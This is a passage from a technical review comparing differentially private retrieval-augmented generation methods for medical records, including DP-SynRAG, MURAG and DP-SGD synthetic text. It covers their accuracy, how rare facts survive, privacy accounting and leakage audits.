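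The total budget ρ also depends heavily on ε and δ. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.001, it is only 0.034, less than the histogram alone used before. If every part of the budget shrank in proportion, each document's influence would fall to about 0.013, and a fact would need about eight times as many supporting documents. Mori and colleagues acknowledge that quality drops substantially at such tight budgets.

The δ of 0.001 is itself lenient, since it is eight times 1/n for a database of 8,000 documents. With δ = 10⁻⁶, which would suit the hospital better, c falls to about 0.083 at ε = 10, so a fact would need about 30 per cent more documents.

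### Which steps matter most

Mori and colleagues removed steps one at a time to test how much each contributed. The table gives accuracy on Medical Synth for three language models, all at ε = 10.

| Version | Phi-4-mini | Gemma 2 (2B) | Llama 3.1 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 67.3% | 67.1% | 61.3% |
| Without removing outliers | 65.9% | 61.5% | 57.7% |
| Without self-filtering | 66.8% | 66.7% | 52.2% |
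| One cluster per document (L = 1) | 42.5% | 51.4% | 29.4% |

Limiting each document to one cluster (L = 1) did by far the most damage. It also lowered accuracy by 3 to 8 percentage points on Movielens and by 8 to 18 points on SearchQA. Mori and colleagues attribute this to documents ending up under irrelevant keywords. Under this limit, a document joins only the cluster of its rarest keyword, which may have little to do with its main subject.

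Cluster size probably matters too. Each cluster gets five times as much privacy budget at L = 1 as at L = 5, so one document can shift a score by 0.24 instead of 0.11. But the average cluster has 16 documents instead of 80, so their combined influence is about 3.9, compared with 8.7 at L = 5. In general, the combined influence of an average cluster grows with √L, because cluster size grows with L while each document's influence falls as 1/√L.

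The gain levels off once documents start joining clusters that fit them less well. With Phi-4-mini, accuracy on Medical Synth was 62.8 per cent at L = 3, 67.9 per cent at L = 7 and 66.1 per cent at L = 10. Results typically varied by about 2 points between runs, so no value of L between 5 and 10 is clearly best.

The evidence for removing outliers is weaker. Removing them helped Gemma by 5.6 points on Medical Synth, but the gain for Phi-4-mini was within the variation between runs, and Gemma did slightly better without this step on Movielens. Self-filtering mainly helped Llama, which gained about 9 points on each database, while the other two models gained less than 3 points.

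The number of keywords, R, matters only when it is very low. With R = 100, accuracy on Medical Synth was 52.8 per cent, as expected when 100 clusters have to cover 100 diseases. Accuracy stayed between 66 and 68 per cent for every tested R from 300 to 1,000. Changing K from 5 to 20 made almost no difference.

Mori and colleagues chose L and k by comparing accuracy on a separate set of validation questions. If a hospital did this with its real records, it would add privacy loss that Theorem 1 does not include. Accuracy varied little across the settings, which suggests that a hospital could use the published values instead without losing much accuracy.

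### What the texts look like

One of the good texts that Mori and colleagues print describes "Patient K", who has sudden weakness in the limbs, uncontrolled gas and a tingling left nostril. The text gives the diagnosis as Flibberflamia Frigibulitis, one of the invented diseases. An assistant could use this text to answer a patient with the same symptoms. The text would be less useful for a question about treatment, because it reaches its 70-token limit just as it begins to describe a treatment plan.

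The patient's name is missing because the documents in a cluster contain different patients' names. No name appears in more than a few documents, so what the model writes in its place is close to random.

One of the bad texts starts like a case file, then turns to a remark about someone's French-sounding nickname. In broken phrases, it goes on to mention confusion and trouble breathing, but it never names a disease. Mori and colleagues attribute such texts to small clusters, where each token is drawn nearly at random.

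Even a text that Mori and colleagues count as good can contain errors. A SearchQA text about the AK-47 rifle gives the correct year it entered service with Russian forces, 1949, but garbles the name of its designer, Mikhail Kalashnikov. An assistant relying on this text could answer a question about the date correctly but get one about the designer wrong.

Perplexity, a standard measure of fluency, would not identify the most useful texts. It measures how unexpected a text is to a language model, and lower values usually indicate smoother writing. With Phi-4-mini on Medical Synth, the original documents had a perplexity of 31, the DP-SynRAG texts 71, and the subset of DP-SynRAG texts that contained the correct disease names 46. Texts from Amin and colleagues' general-purpose method had the lowest perplexity, 11, but they were so generic that the assistant could not identify a single disease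 from them.

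## Accuracy over many queries and which facts survive

With the same total privacy budget, DP-SynRAG and per-answer noise are about equally accurate on a single question, but by the twentieth question DP-SynRAG is much more accurate. Other kinds of synthetic database have done worse than no database. Most of the difference comes from how a generator handles facts that appear in only a small share of the records.

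### DP-SynRAG compared with per-answer noise

Mori and colleagues used two databases besides Medical Synth. Movielens has 4,083 short profiles of people and their favourite films. The assistant has to recommend a film to a new user, and an answer counts as correct if it names one of that user's favourites. SearchQA has 7,054 search-engine snippets, which the assistant uses to answer 102 quiz questions. The researchers tested three small language models and ran each method five times.

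DP-SynRAG had a privacy budget of ε = 10 for all the questions together, while DP-RAG and DPSparseVoteRAG had ε = 10 for each answer. By basic composition, the total ε for each of those two methods was about 10,000 for the 1,000 questions on Medical Synth, 5,000 for the 500 on Movielens and 1,000 for SearchQA. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Database and model | No retrieval | Ordinary RAG | DP-SynRAG (ε = 10 in total) | DP-RAG (ε = 10 per answer) | DPSparseVoteRAG (ε = 10 per answer) |
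|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical Synth, Phi-4-mini | 0 | 87.0 | 67.3 | 59.9 | 48.6 |
| Medical Synth, Gemma 2 | 0 | 85.2 | 67.1 | 67.1 | 32.7 |
| Medical Synth, Llama 3.1 | 0 | 86.2 | 61.3 | 48.9 | 24.6 |
| Movielens, Phi-4-mini | 22.6 | 67.8 | 42.6 | 34.7 | 34.3 |
| Movielens, Gemma 2 | 34.0 | 54.6 | 41.1 | 40.5 | 38.3 |
| Movielens, Llama 3.1 | 43.6 | 70.8 | 54.1 | 56.8 | 55.8 |
| SearchQA, Phi-4-mini | 65.7 | 92.2 | 89.6 | 85.1 | 94.5 |
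| SearchQA, Gemma 2 | 70.6 | 94.1 | 85.1 | 83.1 | 84.5 |
| SearchQA, Llama 3.1 | 88.2 | 95.1 | 91.2 | 84.9 | 94.5 |

DP-SynRAG beat DP-RAG in seven of the nine rows, tied in one and lost in one, although some of the gaps are smaller than the usual variation between runs. One likely reason is that DP-SynRAG's assistant reads several synthetic texts (15 on Movielens, ten on the other two databases) and answers without any noise, so one garbled text does little harm. DP-RAG has to use random draws to write the answer itself.

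Privacy still reduced accuracy substantially. On Medical Synth, DP-SynRAG kept between 71 and 79 per cent of ordinary RAG's accuracy. On Movielens, it achieved only 34 to 44 per cent of the improvement that ordinary RAG made over no retrieval. The SearchQA results for Llama are not very informative because the model already answered 88 per cent of the questions from its general knowledge.

DP-SynRAG's results also varied more between runs. With Phi-4-mini on Medical Synth, the standard deviation was 2.2 points, compared with 0.4 for DP-RAG. DP-RAG draws fresh noise for each of the 1,000 answers, so the effects of the noise largely average out within a run. DP-SynRAG generates its database from a single round of random draws, and a poor text stays in it for every later question. The hospital would generate its database once, and a second attempt would use as much of the privacy budget as the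 first.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Mori and colleagues also compared the methods at equal total budgets. Using Llama 3.1, they fixed the total ε at 3, 5, 10 or 20 and divided DP-RAG's budget equally among 1 to 20 questions. The two methods had similar accuracy for one question. DP-RAG's accuracy fell steadily as the number of questions increased, and by 20 questions it failed completely, even with a total ε of 20. DP-SynRAG's accuracy did not change, because its budget does not depend on the number of questions.

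Dividing ε equally under basic composition leaves ε = 1 for each of 20 answers, which is stricter than necessary for DP-RAG. DP-RAG consists of exponential mechanisms, so the hospital could add up its privacy loss in zCDP instead. At δ = 0.001, a total of ε = 20 corresponds to ρ ≈ 6.5. Each of the 20 answers could then use ρ ≈ 0.33, which alone converts to ε ≈ 3.3.

Better accounting would therefore delay the collapse, probably well past the twentieth question, but not prevent it, because the same total ε spread over 1,000 questions leaves each answer with ε ≈ 0.43.

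### Where per-answer noise wins

DPSparseVoteRAG did better than DP-SynRAG on SearchQA with two of the three models. With Phi-4-mini, it scored 94.5 per cent against 89.6. The gap is five questions out of 102, so it may partly be chance, but DPSparseVoteRAG also scored higher than ordinary RAG, which had no noise.

Noise can't have improved the answers, so the gain more plausibly came from voting. DPSparseVoteRAG is designed to take votes from several dozen documents, which corrects for documents that the model misreads, whereas ordinary RAG read ten snippets in these tests. Tang and colleagues saw something similar with DP-KSA, the keyword method. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and ε = 5 per answer, it beat ordinary RAG on three measures of similarity to the reference answer. Without noise, the keyword method also beat ordinary RAG with small models, but not with the larger Llama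 3.1.

On Medical Synth, DPSparseVoteRAG was the weakest of the three private methods in the table. It saves privacy budget whenever the model can write the next word without the documents. That works for quiz questions whose answers the model partly knows, but no model can guess a name like "Flibberflamia Frigibulitis". Each piece of the name needs a noisy vote, and ε = 10 allows only a few votes. If a hospital wants its assistant to pass on facts the model has never seen, its questions will be more like those in Medical Synth.

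### Synthetic databases that did worse than none

In the MURAG experiments, Wu and colleagues tried a one-time release as a baseline. They generated a synthetic database with Private Evolution and had the model retrieve from it. In many settings, the model's answers were worse than without retrieval, even at ε = 200.

Wu and colleagues blame the objective of Private Evolution, which selects texts that make the synthetic collection resemble the source as a whole. They measured this resemblance by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), where lower is better. With the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model on TriviaQA, raising ε from 10 to 200 improved FID from 0.066 to 0.036, but the answers got worse.

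The small size of the synthetic database is a simpler explanation for the baseline's failure. Wu and colleagues generated 2,000 texts to stand in for about 20 million Wikipedia documents. If they had instead copied 2,000 of the real documents at random, a question with 50 relevant documents would have had at least one of them in the copy only about one time in 200. The baseline would therefore have failed even without privacy protection, so its failure is weak evidence against synthetic databases in general.

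Mori and colleagues tested Private Evolution on an easier task, because their databases were small and each covered a single subject. It still scored zero on Medical Synth with all three models at ε = 10, as did Amin and colleagues' private prediction. On Movielens, Private Evolution raised Phi-4-mini's accuracy from 22.6 to 36.2 per cent but lowered Gemma's from 34.0 to 26.0 per cent.

The worst result came from private prediction on SearchQA, where retrieving from the synthetic texts cut Llama's accuracy from 88.2 to 40.0 per cent and Gemma's from 70.6 to 20.2. Both models could answer most of the questions without retrieval, but the irrelevant text led them to give wrong answers. Because a poor synthetic database can reduce accuracy, a hospital should compare its system's accuracy using the database with its accuracy using no retrieval before adopting it.

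### Facts lost in training

*ContinuousBench* (Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues, 2026) examined whether synthetic text preserves facts that a model could not have known already. One of its two test databases, Geminon, contains about 200,000 texts on invented creatures modelled on Pokémon. The main questions are about details such as a creature's type or weight, each of which appears in about 200 texts.

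The test has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a Gemma 3 model on the database with DP-SGD and have it generate synthetic texts.
2. Train a fresh copy of a Gemma 3 model on those texts.
3. Ask that copy short factual questions, with no documents to consult.

The same base model writes the texts and learns from them, so it cannot have learned general knowledge from a stronger model.

The 4-billion-parameter model answered 1.1 per cent of the Geminon questions before training and 96.4 per cent after training on the original texts. After training on synthetic texts, it answered 92.5 per cent when the texts were made without differential privacy and 3.9 per cent when they were made at ε = 10.

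The paper reports the private results inconsistently. Its detailed tables give 2.9 per cent for that last figure, and for ε = 100 they give 3.8 per cent, while the main text gives 13.7 per cent. By any of these figures, the model learned very few of the facts.

The private texts still read like encyclopedia entries about creatures, but the details were mostly wrong. Their MAUVE score, which measures overall resemblance to the original texts, fell only from 0.83 without privacy to 0.73 at ε = 10. Two separate samples of the original texts scored 0.87 against each other. On the second database, a collection of recent news articles, MAUVE fell further, from 0.74 to 0.43.

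Liu and colleagues then tested whether the facts were lost during private training or later, when the model wrote the synthetic texts. They trained the final model directly on the original texts with DP-SGD. It did only slightly better than the model trained on synthetic texts, so most of the loss must occur during private training. They suggest that clipping may be responsible. Names and numbers are hard to predict, so they tend to produce large gradients, which DP-SGD cuts down the most.

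Private Evolution did no better. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on its texts answered 0.2 per cent of the Geminon questions correctly, compared with 1.0 per cent before training. Voting can only select from what the generator produces, and a generator with no information about the creatures will produce wrong facts. Private Evolution also generated a news article that wrongly gave Taylor Swift's birthplace as Swansea, Wales.

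### Why the findings differ

DP-SynRAG answered 67 per cent of questions about invented diseases at ε = 10, while the model in ContinuousBench answered about 4 per cent of questions about invented creatures. The two tests differ in how the synthetic text was made, how the model used it, and how common the facts were.

Rare facts are easier to supply through retrieval than through training. An assistant can answer from a single correct passage if it retrieves it, but a model usually needs many examples of a fact in its training data before it can recall it. Even after training on the original Geminon texts, the 4-billion-parameter model answered only 5 per cent of the questions about facts that appeared once.

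But this explains only a small part of the gap. Training on non-private synthetic text worked very well, so the questions were learnable from text that contained the facts. Private Evolution also failed in both kinds of test, with zero accuracy on Medical Synth when the assistant could retrieve Private Evolution's texts. Liu and colleagues did not try retrieval from the DP-SGD texts, but those texts can't contain many facts that their generator never learned.

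The choice of generator matters more. ContinuousBench tested DP-SGD fine-tuning and Private Evolution, neither of which groups records by subject before extracting information from them. DP-SynRAG does group them first. On Medical Synth, it scored at least 61 per cent with every model, while two generators without that step scored zero at the same ε.

The facts in ContinuousBench were also rarer relative to the size of the database. An average disease in Medical Synth appears in 80 of 8,000 records, or 1 per cent, while a typical Geminon fact appears in 200 of 200,000, or 0.1 per cent. This share determines how often a method that samples records at random draws one containing the fact. The DP-SGD runs used batches of up to 512 records, so even at the largest size, a given Geminon fact appeared in about one record for every two batches. DP-SGD also added enough noise to every batch to hide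 any single record's contribution.

The news questions show the effect of repetition more directly. The table gives the accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter model with texts from a generator of the same size. The groups overlap because a fact with 800 supporting records is also counted in every row above.

| Records stating the fact | Questions | Before training | Synthetic text, ε = 10 | Synthetic text without privacy |
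|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any number | 1,415 | 8.3% | 11.3% | 42.7% |
| At least 200 | 560 | 14.1% | 19.6% | 65.5% |
| At least 400 | 266 | 14.7% | 25.2% | 80.5% |
| At least 600 | 133 | 16.5% | 28.6% | 88.7% |
| At least 800 | 54 | 16.7% | 40.7% | 94.4% |

(The paper's main text gives 5.8 per cent instead of 19.6 for facts with at least 200 records, but two of its detailed tables agree on 19.6.)

Facts begin to survive in the private text only when hundreds of articles repeat them. Even at 800 articles, the private text gives less than a third of the improvement that non-private text gives. The last row is also based on only 54 questions.

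Liu and colleagues also used a much stricter δ, about 1.6 in a million compared with Mori and colleagues' 0.001. This difference can't explain the gap, because the Geminon facts were still mostly lost at ε = 100.

### How many records a fact needs

Mori and colleagues sorted the Phi-4-mini results on the Medical Synth questions by support count, here the number of records that name the correct disease.

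| Records naming the disease | DP-RAG (ε = 10 per answer) | DP-SynRAG (ε = 10 in total) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 0% | 0.7% |
| 30 to 60 | 13.7% | 25.8% |
| 60 to 90 | 41.8% | 64.2% |
| 90 to 120 | 62.6% | 72.4% |
| 120 to 150 | 81.2% | 75.9% |
| Over 150 | 75.1% | 79.1% |

Both designs need many records that agree. The average is 67 per cent, but the assistant almost never names some diseases and names others about three times out of four.

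Mori and colleagues give formulas and settings that imply a threshold where the change should occur, though they do not calculate it. At a temperature of 1, if m documents all strongly favour the same next token, that token becomes e^(2cm) times as likely as almost any other, where c is the most that one document can shift a token's score.

Phi-4-mini has a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens. The favoured token becomes more likely than all the others combined when e^(2cm) exceeds 200,000, which means

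2cm > ln 200,000 ≈ 12.2.

At the published settings, c is about 0.107, so the threshold is m ≈ 57.

With 57 documents, the model writes the favoured token only half the time, and a disease name is several tokens long. The chance of getting a whole five-token name right is about 3 per cent with 57 documents, 74 per cent with 70 and 96 per cent with 80. It rises steeply because each extra document multiplies the odds of the favoured token by the same factor.

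Measured accuracy rises fastest around this point, from 26 per cent for diseases with 30 to 60 records to 64 per cent for those with 60 to 90, but the rise is more gradual than the formula predicts. Below the threshold, the formula predicts almost no correct names, yet the assistant answered a quarter of the questions correctly. A record can join up to five clusters, so several texts may be generated about the same disease, and the assistant needs only one of them to contain the correct name. The extra term in DP-RAG that favours fluent text would also help, if Mori and colleagues' program kept it.

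Above the threshold, accuracy levels off at just under 80 per cent. Removing outliers leaves each cluster with about 80 documents, so a disease with 150 records influences each text only slightly more than one with 80. Ordinary RAG reached only 87 per cent with this model.

The threshold, ln(vocabulary size)/(2c), depends on the privacy budget but not on the number of records, so it is a smaller share of a larger database. At a δ of 10⁻⁶, the threshold is about 74 records, or 1 in 5,400 of the hospital's 400,000. That is a much smaller share than that of the facts DP-SGD lost in ContinuousBench.

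The records must first end up in the same cluster, though. A word found in 74 records would stand out clearly from the noise in the keyword counts, but it would not be among the 500 most common words in a database of that size. To include it, the hospital would need many thousands of keywords, and nobody has tested DP-SynRAG with that many.

At ε = 1 and δ = 0.001, the threshold is about 460 records. Most of the facts that make a hospital's records more useful than a medical textbook would probably appear in fewer records than that.

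### Does privacy require the loss of rare facts?

Mori and colleagues consider the failure on rare diseases inherent to DP. They argue that DP has to limit every record's influence, so any private system will depend on repetition across records. An assistant that could reliably answer questions about a rare disease would reveal that the database contains patients with that disease, making those patients easier to identify.

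The argument is correct for a fact found in a single record, and the experiments support it. Liu and colleagues tested a 4-billion-parameter model on Geminon facts that appear only once. After training on synthetic text generated at ε = 10, the model answered 0.8 per cent of the questions correctly, no better than its 0.9 per cent before training.

The argument is much weaker for a disease with 30 records. DP hides whether any one patient is in the database, and removing one of 30 patients leaves 29 who have the disease. A simpler release shows how much DP would allow. Suppose the hospital has a public list of diseases and symptoms and publishes a noisy count for every pair, such as "asthma and wheezing". If each record contains one disease and five symptoms, it adds 1 to five counts, so the sensitivity is √5.

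Spending DP-SynRAG's whole budget (ρ ≈ 2.2) on these counts would add noise with a standard deviation of only about 1.1, so a pair that occurs in ten records would stand out clearly from pairs that never occur. At ε = 1, the standard deviation would be about 8.6, and a pair would need to occur in perhaps 50 records to stand out, still far fewer than the 460 that DP-SynRAG needs.

At these settings, DP itself does not rule out preserving a disease that appears in 10 or 20 records. DP-SynRAG loses it because the method divides its privacy budget among 70 tokens in each of up to five clusters, and most of those tokens are ordinary phrasing. The table of counts needs little privacy budget because the hospital has decided in advance what to record, but it would omit any side effect or treatment that was not on the list.

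The hospital might still prefer not to reveal that ten of its patients have a disease, since someone who knows one of them could draw conclusions about the rest. That is a sensible reason to leave rare diseases out, but it goes beyond DP's guarantee to each individual.

Liu and colleagues argue that no reasonable setting of DP should erase information found in hundreds or thousands of independent records. Their example is a collection of clinical notes in which thousands of records describe a condition's symptoms, treatment and complications. They think a generator that writes fluent notes but loses these basic facts has not meaningfully preserved the collection. They do not say exactly where individual information ends and general knowledge begins.

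The two positions are compatible, because Mori and colleagues excuse failures on facts with fewer than about 30 records, while Liu and colleagues criticise failures on facts with more than 200. DP-SynRAG does reasonably well by the second standard, with 79 per cent accuracy on diseases that have more than 150 records, but DP-SGD and Private Evolution do not meet it. DP-SynRAG usually loses facts that appear in roughly 10 to 60 records, although DP at ε = 10 would allow them to survive. Many uncommon conditions would be in this range even at a large hospital. A condition with a prevalence of 1 in 5,000 would affect about 33 of the 163,840 patients at University Hospital Essen.

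Better clustering could help with part of this range by grouping more of the relevant records together. For the rest, a generator would have to use less of its privacy budget on phrasing. InvisibleInk does this to some extent by using budget only for the difference that the private records make to each token. However, Vinod and colleagues judged its texts by their resemblance to real ones, not by the facts in them.

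### DP-SynRAG and MURAG

MURAG is the strongest alternative to a one-time release because it also keeps the total privacy loss fixed over many questions. No study appears to have compared it with DP-SynRAG. Mori and colleagues tested DP-SynRAG against DP-RAG and DPSparseVoteRAG, and Wu and colleagues tested MURAG against Private Evolution. Zhang's October 2026 survey lists MURAG and DP-SynRAG side by side but includes no experiments.

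The published accuracies aren't directly comparable because the databases, models and numbers of questions all differ. But Mori and colleagues' databases are small enough to allow an estimate of how MURAG would perform on them with a total privacy budget of ε = 10.

On Medical Synth, MURAG would run out of documents. Each answer needs 30 to 50, and at M = 1 the system can use each document only once, so the 8,000 documents would be enough for at most about 270 of the 1,000 answers. After that, the model could not name any of the invented diseases. If the answers before that point were as accurate as DPSparseVoteRAG's with Phi-4-mini, MURAG would get 8 to 13 per cent of all the questions right, compared with 67 per cent for DP-SynRAG. Storing earlier answers and retrieving them for later patients would narrow the gap.

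On SearchQA, the order could be reversed, with MURAG ahead of DP-SynRAG. Mori and colleagues chose questions with 40 to 100 snippets that contain the answer, and the database has about 69 snippets per question. Most snippets are therefore probably relevant to only one question, so MURAG could give nearly every question a fresh set of documents. With a total ε of 10, its accuracy might come close to the 94.5 per cent that DPSparseVoteRAG achieved with Phi-4-mini at a total ε of about 1,000. DP-SynRAG scored 89.6 per cent with a total ε of 10.

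Which system is more accurate therefore depends largely on how often people ask about the same records. Zhang notes that benchmarks with unrelated questions favour per-document budgets, and that related questions about the same records are closer to clinical use. A researcher who puts 100 unrelated questions to a large archive might do better with MURAG. A hospital assistant that answers questions about asthma every day would use up the privacy budgets of its asthma records, so DP-SynRAG has the advantage there.

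## What the privacy guarantee covers in a running system

A hospital that reads "ε = 10" in a paper still knows little about how well the system would protect its patients. Zhang argues that the number means something only when the paper also specifies three other things:

- the protected unit, which is what one database contains and its neighbour lacks, such as a single document or everything about one person
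- the span of use, which is how many answers or releases the ε covers
- the observable, which is everything an outsider can see, including any citations, logs and response times.

The two designs differ most in how many answers the privacy guarantee covers. An ε of 10 covers one answer in DP-RAG, a series of answers in MURAG, and every answer drawn from the synthetic database in DP-SynRAG.

Even in DP-SynRAG, though, the guarantee covers only one run of the generator. Ponomareva and colleagues point out that every other use of the same records, including trial runs, other models and later releases, has its own privacy loss. If the hospital used the same settings to generate a second database for outside researchers, the total privacy loss for the two would be about ε = 15 at δ = 0.001. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend tracking everything made from a data source, although they think one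 guarantee for all of an organisation's uses may not be practical yet.

### One document or one patient

All five RAG systems in Zhang's survey protect a document. This protects a patient equally well only if each patient has exactly one document.

Suppose a patient has twenty records in a system with a document-level ε of 10. Removing one record changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^10, so removing all twenty can change it by a factor of up to e^200. The general bound for the patient is therefore ε = 200, which provides no meaningful protection.

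The bound on δ becomes useless even sooner. For a patient with m records, it is

δ · (1 + e^ε + e^(2ε) + … + e^((m−1)ε)).

At ε = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁴ for one record, the δ for two records is already about 2.2. A δ of 1 or more allows any privacy loss, so the bound of 200 guarantees nothing for a method whose δ is above zero.

zCDP handles groups better. If one record has a privacy loss of ρ, m records have at most m²ρ. DP-SynRAG's ρ of about 2.20 becomes 8.8 for a patient with two records, or ε ≈ 24 at δ = 0.001. For twenty records it becomes 880, or ε ≈ 1,040. A particular patient may be better off than this. If her twenty records never shared a keyword or a cluster, the total would be only 20ρ, or ε ≈ 79. But someone with a chronic illness has many similar records, which join the same clusters.

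At DP-SynRAG's published settings, a fact needs roughly 57 agreeing records to survive. A patient with 80 notes about the same rare disease could meet that threshold alone. Her name is in all 80 notes, so it could leak along with the diagnosis.

University Hospital Essen's 3.2 million passages come from 163,840 patients, or about 20 each. If the hospital treated every passage as a separate record, the patient in this example, who has 20 records, would be average.

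Grislain suggests one of the two main remedies, which is to merge everything about a person into one document so that document-level and person-level protection are the same. Zhang notes that this also changes retrieval, because the system then has to score and fetch the records of the patient's asthma, knee operation and skin rash together.

The alternative is to keep at most b records per patient and run the generator at a smaller budget, roughly ε/b. With b = 1, the generator can use the full ε, but Essen would have to discard about 95 per cent of its passages. For DP-SGD, Ponomareva and colleagues describe more precise accounting that makes a larger b practical, and they report a suggestion to set b to the median number of records per person.

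Both remedies require the hospital to know which records belong to whom. A patient registered under two numbers counts as two people, which doubles her ε. A note about one patient may also describe a relative's illness. Published tests don't show how much these problems matter. Koga and colleagues and Wu and colleagues used medical dialogues in which each conversation counts as one document, and neither group reports how many conversations came from the same person.

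### The choice of δ

Mori and colleagues used δ = 0.001 for a database of 8,000 documents. A procedure that publishes each document in full with probability 1 in 1,000 satisfies DP with ε = 0 and the same δ, yet it would publish about eight complete patient records from this database.

DP-SynRAG cannot fail in this way because its guarantee comes from zCDP. If an output were possible with John Smith's record but impossible without it, the Rényi divergence between the two cases would be infinite, and no finite ρ would satisfy the definition. The noise that gives ε = 10 at δ = 0.001 also satisfies DP at any smaller δ, with a somewhat larger ε.

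| δ | ε for DP-SynRAG's published settings | Full records that δ alone would tolerate, out of 8,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10 | 8 |
| 0.00005 (about 1/n^1.1) | 11.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.000001 | 13.2 | 0.008 |

The middle row uses the example δ from Ponomareva and colleagues. This value is not very strict, since the hypothetical procedure would still have about a one in three chance of publishing somebody's record.

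At δ = 10⁻⁶, the tighter conversion proved by Canonne and colleagues lowers ε from 13.2 to about 12.4, but Ponomareva and colleagues consider the formal guarantee weak or absent when ε is above 10. DP-SynRAG's published settings therefore count as "reasonable" only because their δ is so lenient.

In DP-KSA, by contrast, δ describes a failure that could really happen, in which the stability test wrongly approves a set of keywords. At δ = 10⁻⁴ per answer, the chance of at least one such failure in 1,000 answers could be nearly 10 per cent.

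### Showing the sources

Doctors may want to see the passages behind an answer. With query-time noise, the hospital cannot show them.

Suppose the assistant displays the records it retrieved, and John Smith's is the best match for a question. With his record in the database, the probability that it appears on the screen is 1. Without it, the probability is 0. The definition of DP then requires

1 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ,

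so δ must be at least 1, whatever the value of ε. Adding noise to the answer doesn't help, because the leak is in the citation. Nor does choosing at random which real records to show. DP would still allow each identifiable record to appear with probability at most δ, which at 10⁻⁶ means once in a million questions.

A system that retrieves from a synthetic database can show its passages without weakening the privacy guarantee, because displaying them is post-processing. The hospital could even publish the whole database. A reader can check that the answer follows from the passage, but not that the passage is true, because "Patient K" does not exist and has no chart to confirm the diagnosis.

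Logs of the assistant's conversations still need separate protection, because the guarantee does not cover the people who ask questions.

### What would void the one-time guarantee

*Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025) calls common pitfalls in applying DP "privacy hazards". For a synthetic database, the most obvious hazard is falling back to the source database when the synthetic passages don't contain the answer to a question. Other hazards arise before the service launches.

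Mori and colleagues tuned the number of keywords per document and the length of the synthetic texts using the average length of the records, and the stated ε does not include this step. The omission did no harm because the patients were invented, but a hospital using real records should account for it. An average over 400,000 records can be protected with little privacy loss. If the hospital counts at most 1,000 tokens per record, one patient's record changes the average by at most about 0.0025 tokens. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 tokens then gives a ρ of only 0.00005. Choosing settings by their accuracy on real records is harder to make private, so tuning on public data is safer.

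DP-SynRAG's filter uses only the synthetic texts. Staff might also want to delete texts that contradict the real charts or closely resemble a real patient, but either check requires reading the source database again, which can invalidate the privacy proof even when the deletion is meant to protect privacy.

While it runs, DP-SynRAG produces keywords for each document, lists of cluster members and token scores for each record. Its privacy theorem assumes that no outsider sees these in logs or working files. The random seed must stay secret too, since anyone who has it can recompute the noise and subtract it from the keyword counts. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend working in an isolated environment, avoiding direct human access to the raw data and deleting intermediate files automatically.

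Programming errors can weaken the privacy guarantee. Privacy calculations for DP-SGD usually assume that each batch is an independent random sample. Most software shuffles the records and works through them in fixed-size batches, and Ponomareva and colleagues report that the true ε can then be up to four times the calculated one. Some models also let records in the same batch affect each other. For example, a mixture-of-experts model sends each token to one of several subnetworks, and some versions limit how many tokens each subnetwork accepts. One record can then displace another's tokens, so clipping no longer limits the first record's influence. The same interaction would invalidate DP-SynRAG's proof, which assumes that a record changes only its own scores.

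### Patient names in the answers

Mori and colleagues also measured leakage directly by counting how often a full name from the Medical Synth database appeared in an answer. They tested 1,000 ordinary questions about symptoms, then 100 questions intended to obtain names, using the same privacy budgets as in the accuracy tests.

| Model | Questions | Ordinary RAG | DP-RAG | DP-SynRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
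| Phi-4-mini | 1,000 ordinary | 4 | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| Phi-4-mini | 100 targeted | 85 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Gemma 2 | 1,000 ordinary | 12 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 | 100 targeted | 90 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 | 1,000 ordinary | 22 | 6 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 | 100 targeted | 81 | 0 | 1 |

Without protection, Llama revealed 22 names to people who asked only about their symptoms. DP-SynRAG reduced the number to 2.4. Both private methods almost eliminated name leaks from targeted questions, and the differences between them are too small to show which is safer.

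Some of the remaining names may not be leaks. A model that writes a medical record often invents a name for the patient, and the database may contain someone with that name. Mori and colleagues could not distinguish such coincidences from names that came from the records.

### An audit with a control group

In *Phantoms and Disclosures*, Amin, Das and colleagues (2026) call these coincidences phantom disclosures and measure them with an audit. They randomly split each dataset in half and generated synthetic text from only one half. They then looked for details that occurred in a single record of the full dataset, such as a phone number, and counted how many from each half appeared in the synthetic text. The unused half acts as a control group, because any match with it must be a coincidence.

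| Method | Dataset | Matches with records used | Matches with records held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting by Gemini 3 Flash | Postings | 116 | 5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Finance | 492 | 271 |
| DP-SGD fine-tuning, ε = 10 | Finance | 15 | 11 |

The rewriting model had instructions to leave out personal information, but almost all the matches came from the records it had rewritten. Ordinary fine-tuning also leaked, though its total of 763 matches greatly overstates the leakage. With DP-SGD, the split of 15 to 11 is consistent with chance.

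Searching for exact matches can miss a leak when the model changes the wording. For rewritten *New York Times* comments, the researchers compared meanings instead and could tell used comments from unused ones with an AUC of 0.93, where 0.5 is guessing. They calculated that no procedure with an ε below about 5.3 would plausibly leak this much.

Their own tests found no significant leakage from DP-SGD in any of the three datasets. However, an older test they also ran, from *The Canary's Echo* (Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues, 2025), found a weak but statistically significant signal in one dataset, with an AUC of 0.56. That is well within what a DP guarantee of ε = 10 allows.

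### Why low leakage does not show that the bound is tight

The proof gives an upper limit on ε. An audit gives a lower limit, because it can only show that the leak is at least a certain size. If the audit's limit is higher than the proof's, the proof or the program contains an error. If the audit's limit is much lower, either the proof's bound is not tight, meaning that the worst possible leak is well below what the bound allows, or the audit is too weak to find the worst leak.

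Zhang reports that membership attacks on two per-query systems, DPSparseVoteRAG and MURAG, had AUCs between 0.45 and 0.53 at ε = 10, compared with 0.61 to 0.66 without protection. But ε = 10 allows an AUC of up to 0.99995, so a result near 0.5 is almost no evidence of whether the privacy bound is tight. Even ε = 1 allows 0.73, which is more than these attacks achieved against the unprotected systems, so the tests alone could not rule out ε = 1 for a system with no privacy protection.

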